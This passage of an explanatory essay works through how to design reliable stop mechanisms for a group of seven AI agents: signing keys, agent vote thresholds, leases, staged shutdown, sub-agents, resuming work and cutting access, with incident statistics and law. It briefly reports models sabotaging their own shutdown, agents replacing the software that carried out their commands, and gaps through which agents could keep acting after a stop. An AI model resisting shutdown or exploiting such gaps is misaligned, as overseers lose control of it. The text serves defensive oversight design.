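If the operator loses the signing key, nobody can order a stop, and if someone steals it, the thief can stop the group at will. Suppose three managers could hold keys. Each is unreachable 5% of the time and has a 1% chance per year of having the key stolen, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance that nobody can order a stop | Chance per year that thieves can order one |
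|---|---|---|
| One manager, who holds the only key | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of three managers | 0.01% | 3% |
| Any two of three managers | 0.7% | 0.03% |

Requiring two of three signatures does better than a single key on both counts, but the group has to wait for two people to respond.

Resuming work should require a different key, so that someone who steals a stop key can halt the agents but not start them. The thief could still send a new stop order after every resumption until the group removes the stolen key from its list. The agents' ordinary programs must therefore be able to change that list while the models are halted.

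A genuine order can also be a mistake. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give the example of an AI system that runs a city's electrical grid and shuts it down because one person tells it to, which could cause many people to suffer or die. Where a mistaken shutdown would do this much harm, the order should require more than one signature.

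### Letting the agents vote to stop

The operator may be asleep when the deletions begin, so the company can also let the agents stop themselves. An agent that sees a reason to stop signs a vote naming the incident and sends it to all the other agents. Any k votes from different agents form a certificate, and every correct agent that receives the certificate forwards it and halts. Votes only accumulate, so the agents don't need consensus on the order of the votes.

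Two conditions limit k:

- k ≥ f + 1. Faulty agents can cast f votes, and these must not be enough to force a stop.
- k ≤ n − f. Faulty agents can refuse to vote, and the n − f correct ones must be able to stop the group without them.

For n = 7 and f = 2, k can be 3, 4 or 5. It can be smaller than the usual quorum of five because agents never vote to continue, so no contradictory certificate can exist. Both conditions on k can be met whenever n is at least 2f + 1. With f = 2, five agents are therefore enough to stop safely, although consensus on resuming requires seven.

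Correct agents can also misjudge the evidence. As in the section on shared mistakes, let e be the number of correct agents that may wrongly endorse a false alarm, and u the number that may fail to support a true one. The conditions become

f + e + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f − u.

One mistaken agent raises the lower limit on k from 3 to 4, and two raise it to 5. With three mistaken agents in a group of seven, no value of k works.

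The next table shows the choice for n = 7 and f = 2. The percentages assume that each of the five correct agents has a 10% chance of voting to stop on a false alarm and a 20% chance of not voting in a real emergency. The two faulty agents always do whatever causes the error.

| k | Largest e | Largest u | False alarms that stop the group | Emergencies that don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 41% | 6% |
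| 4 | 1 | 1 | 8% | 26% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.9% | 67% |

Without any faulty agents, k = 4 would give only 0.3% false stops and 3% missed stops. All these figures assume that agents make mistakes independently, so copies of one model would probably do worse.

A clear rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it. Pilots must abort a landing if the approach is unstable, but according to a study that Perez cites, they do so in only about 3% of such cases. Ordinary code could therefore cast an agent's vote when, say, more than ten backups disappear within a minute.

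The company can also set different thresholds for different measures. Three votes could suspend all deletions for ten minutes, while a full halt would require five votes. California's rules for oil refineries make a similar distinction between recommending a shutdown because of a safety hazard, which any employee may do, and ordering one, which the qualified operator in charge of the unit may do.

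### Leases: stopping when no message arrives

A stop order or certificate has to reach the agents to stop them. But a lease is a permission to operate that expires unless someone renews it, so an agent that receives no renewal stops.

Railways used this principle long before computers. When a train broke down, its guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail. When a charge went off, the driver of the next train had to stop and then proceed cautiously. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 required him to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Perez also cites proposals to build leases into AI chips, so that the chips would stop working unless their licence key was regularly renewed.

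Suppose the operator's server grants each agent a lease of 30 seconds, and the agent's program starts no action without a valid lease. To stop the group, the server grants no more leases. Two things determine how long the last agent can continue:

- The program measures the 30 seconds on its own clock. If the clock is up to 1% slow, they can last 30/0.99 = 30.3 real seconds.
- Just before the lease expires, the program may start one more action, which takes up to 5 seconds.

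With lease length L, clock error ρ and action time A, the longest time to stop is

L/(1 − ρ) + A = 30.3 + 5 = 35.3 seconds.

Message delays don't appear in the formula because the program counts the lease from the moment it sends the request. The server can only grant the lease after that, so a slow network only shortens the time the agent can use. The program puts a random number in each request and accepts only a grant that repeats it, so nobody can reuse an old grant. The limit of 35.3 seconds therefore holds even if an attacker blocks every message.

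The 35-second limit doesn't hold if an action takes longer than five seconds. A cloud service that has been told to delete a thousand files may keep deleting them long after the agent's lease has expired. A program may also check its lease, freeze for ten minutes on an overloaded machine, and then send its command. The service can prevent both problems by checking the lease itself before each step. Even when the limit holds, 35 seconds is too slow to stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

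#### Renewals and outages

To allow for lost messages, an agent can ask for a new lease after a third of the old one has passed, and keep retrying if it gets no answer.

| Lease | Longest time to stop | Renewals per day for seven agents | Outage that stops every agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 8 seconds | 604,800 | about 3 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 35.3 seconds | 60,480 | about 30 seconds |
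| 5 minutes | 308 seconds | 6,048 | about 5 minutes |

Renewals put little load on the server. Even 1,000 agents with 30-second leases send only 100 requests per second. False stops are a bigger problem. If the server is unreachable for one minute every week, all the agents stop every week with 30-second leases but never with five-minute leases. Some agents stop sooner than the table shows, because an agent about to renew its 30-second lease has only 20 seconds left.

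Several servers can share the task so that one crash doesn't halt everything. Suppose there are s servers, up to g of them are faulty, and an agent needs valid leases from m of them to keep running. Then m must be at least g + 1, or the faulty servers could keep the agent running on their own. It must also be at most s − g, or they could halt the agent by not renewing its leases. With three servers and one fault, m must be 2, so the 35.3 seconds begin only after the stop order has reached both correct servers.

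Leases are suitable only where doing nothing is safe. Critch and Krueger point out that a system driving a car or flying an aircraft can't simply stop steering. They treat shutdown as a kind of handoff, in which the system safely passes control to people or another system. Such an agent has to begin the handoff before its lease expires.

The three designs can also work together, with each agent halting on a signed order, a certificate or an expired lease. A real stop then fails only if all three fail, but any one of them can cause a false stop.

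### Silent agents and simultaneous stops

An operator can't tell from silence whether an agent has crashed or is only slow. So if every agent except Agent 4 acknowledges a stop order, the operator doesn't know whether Agent 4 has halted or is still working. Heartbeats, regular messages showing that an agent is running, don't solve this, because a missing heartbeat may only be delayed.

With a lease, once 35.3 seconds have passed since the last grant, the operator can conclude without checking that Agent 4 has stopped, if it is correct. This conclusion depends on the speed of Agent 4's clock rather than the speed of the network, and clocks are usually much more predictable.

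Even leases can't make all agents stop at exactly the same instant. Computer scientists know this as the coordinated attack problem. Two generals will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger they send. If the first general proposes a time, he can't be sure the message arrived. If the second confirms it, she can't be sure her confirmation arrived, and so on.

To prove that no protocol works, suppose one guaranteed that Agents 2 and 7 stop either at the same instant or not at all, even though any message may get lost. Of all the runs in which both stop, take one with the fewest delivered messages, and say the last of these went from Agent 2 to Agent 7. Now suppose the network loses that message and everything sent after it. Agent 2 still receives the same messages, so it stops as before, and Agent 7 must stop at the same instant. But this run has one delivered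 message fewer, which is a contradiction. The argument fails only if both agents stop in a run where no messages arrive, and then they would stop whether or not anyone had given an order.

With a lease, an agent stops by default unless it receives a renewal, but renewals have the same problem, since a renewal can reach Agent 2 and not Agent 7. If every message is guaranteed to arrive within Δ and all clocks agree, the operator can set a future time for every agent to stop. Otherwise, the company has to plan for a period when some agents have stopped and others are still working.

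### Stopping in a safe order

Critch and Krueger describe two dangers of stopping a group of agents. Shutdowns that are safe one at a time may be unsafe together, just as a hospital can manage without one doctor but not without all of them. And if only part of the group stops, normal actions by the rest can become dangerous, in the way that a takeoff is usually safe but not when the air traffic controllers are on strike.

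If one agent would be dangerous without another, the dependent agent should stop first. In the group of seven, for example, Agent 7 shouldn't install software once Agent 3 has stopped watching the logs and Agent 2 has stopped making backups. Agents 6 and 7 should therefore stop in the first stage, along with Agent 5, which might otherwise restart the halted agents. Agents 2 and 4 stop next, once Agent 4 has withdrawn the access that the others no longer need. Agent 3 stops last, so that the logs cover the whole shutdown. If two agents depend on each other, they must first reach a point where neither needs the other, for instance by finishing a shared task.

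If every stage waits for all its agents to confirm, one faulty agent can delay the shutdown forever. With leases, the operator can move on after 35.3 seconds, so three stages take at most 106 seconds. In an emergency, the operator can withdraw the permission to delete files immediately and shut down the rest in order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.

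A halted system may depend on something still running. In 2013, a railway engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied with air. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

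### Sub-agents and unfinished work

Stopping an agent doesn't necessarily stop other agents it has started. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a coordinating agent pass its shutdown on to its sub-agents. As a backup, it suggests time limits that end orphaned agents automatically and caps on how many sub-agents can run at once.

Time limits can add up if each agent grants leases to its own sub-agents. Suppose Agent 6 has a sub-agent, which has a sub-agent of its own, and all leases last 30 seconds. Agent 6 can renew its sub-agent's lease just before its own expires, and the sub-agent can do the same one level down. The last of the three can then take up to 3 × 30.3 + 5 = 95.9 seconds to stop. If all sub-agents have to get their leases directly from the operator's server, the limit stays at 35.3 seconds, however many levels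 there are.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that a shutdown has to cover scheduled actions and programs that run independently of the agent. Stopping the agent may trigger new activity, as when Agent 5 restarts a service. The operator therefore needs a record of everything each agent has started. If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to interrupt unrelated tasks to be sure of stopping the right ones.

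Critch and Krueger also ask what it means to shut down a system that has already sent a copy of its code to another system. A company can limit the damage by giving credentials only to registered agents, so an unregistered copy can't use the company's systems. The copy may still act elsewhere, and a shutdown can't recall an email that has been sent and may not reverse a change to another organisation's database.

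### Resuming work

Resuming should be harder than stopping, because a mistaken "resume" can undo a correct stop. Three votes might halt the seven agents, for example, while resuming takes five votes and the operator's signature. A resume command also needs an agreed position in the log, for the reasons given in the section on consensus.

Suppose stop 14 is in force and five agents vote to resume, while three vote for stop 15 because of new deletions. The two sets of voters may share only one agent, which may be faulty, so both votes can succeed. If the "resume" specifies the stop it cancels, as suggested earlier, it ends stop 14 but leaves stop 15 in force.

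While the group is halted, the agents' ordinary programs must keep running so that the agents can vote. The models can examine the evidence with read-only access. Old commands may still be waiting in queues, so each resumption should start a new numbered period. Every command carries the number of its period, and services reject commands from earlier periods.

The agents' stop order shouldn't expire by itself, because time alone doesn't repair a fault. Resuming should depend on conditions, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator grounded the model in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return, and lifted the ban only after specifying the corrections that each aircraft needed before it could fly again. Once the operator has confirmed the repair, the agents can return in reverse order, with Agent 3 watching the logs before Agents 6 and 7 change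 anything.

### Cutting access outside the agent

An agent may receive a stop order and disobey it. In experiments, some models have sabotaged their own shutdown even after being told to allow it. A mistaken or hijacked agent may also keep working. The agents in the July incident replaced software that executed their commands. The company therefore needs controls that an agent can't change.

As Perez explains, a model's output has no effect until an ordinary program carries it out. An operator can block that program's access regardless of what the model writes. Perez lists six places to intervene, and something may continue after each of them:

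| Place | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Instructions it has already issued |
| Access to tools and services | Company using the agent | Attempts through another tool or route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | The same program, restarted elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The agent's program and its pending tool calls |
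| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Copies on other processors |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

Cutting the power may also destroy the logs that investigators need. In the July incident, the agents exchanged messages through a shared software repository, which was another place to intervene.

For the seven agents, withdrawing access to tools and services is probably the most practical choice. Agent 4 normally manages credentials, but it may be the hijacked one, so the operator needs a separate account that can withdraw access. The operator should also check how long existing access tokens remain valid. If a service accepts a token for an hour without checking whether it has been withdrawn, an agent can keep using that service for up to an hour after the operator withdraws access, as it could under a one-hour lease.

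Commercial tools for stopping agents are appearing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites NVIDIA's announcement of a platform that runs each agent in an isolated environment. If an agent tries to leave its environment, the platform can quarantine it from separate hardware. This description comes from NVIDIA, not from an independent test.

Attackers can also target the controls themselves. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown. The operator's controls therefore need their own machines and accounts, and regular tests. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing faults such as delayed responses and unavailable sub-agents into a test system. The company could issue a stop order during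 such a test and measure whether everything halts within 35.3 seconds.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez examined 1,400 reports from a public database of AI incidents and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. Two language models from different companies classified each incident independently, and Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had fixed in advance. In 972 incidents, or about 80%, nobody stopped the system while it was causing harm. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers stopped the system in most of the other 241, and a technical mechanism in the system itself did so in only 32.

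In 340 of the incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. Perez classified the other 632 as lacking either the legal or institutional authority to stop it (506 cases) or the technology (126). For systems that act autonomously, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Most of these 35 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they provide little evidence about groups like the seven.

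The 80% figure also isn't the failure rate of stop mechanisms, because the database collects cases in which something went wrong, and a stop that prevents harm may never appear in it. The split between authority and technology is even less certain. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop would have been feasible, and Perez counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by convention.

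### What the law requires

Perez also compared forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, and only three of these apply to an AI system in operation: the EU AI Act, a South Korean law and Vietnam's AI law.

Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU AI Act will require providers to build in a stop button or similar procedure that the people overseeing the system can use to make it "come to a halt in a safe state". Companies that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to believe it presents a risk. Agents that maintain a company's cloud systems may well fall outside the high-risk category.

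The Act doesn't authorize any public authority to press the stop button, though the European Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In South Korea, the heads of central government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people. In Vietnam, developers and providers must respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and authorities can also order a suspension.

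None of the forty documents provides for stopping a system in several places at once, and the EU AI Act doesn't define a safe state for a group of agents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the United States in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would also have addressed false stops by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.
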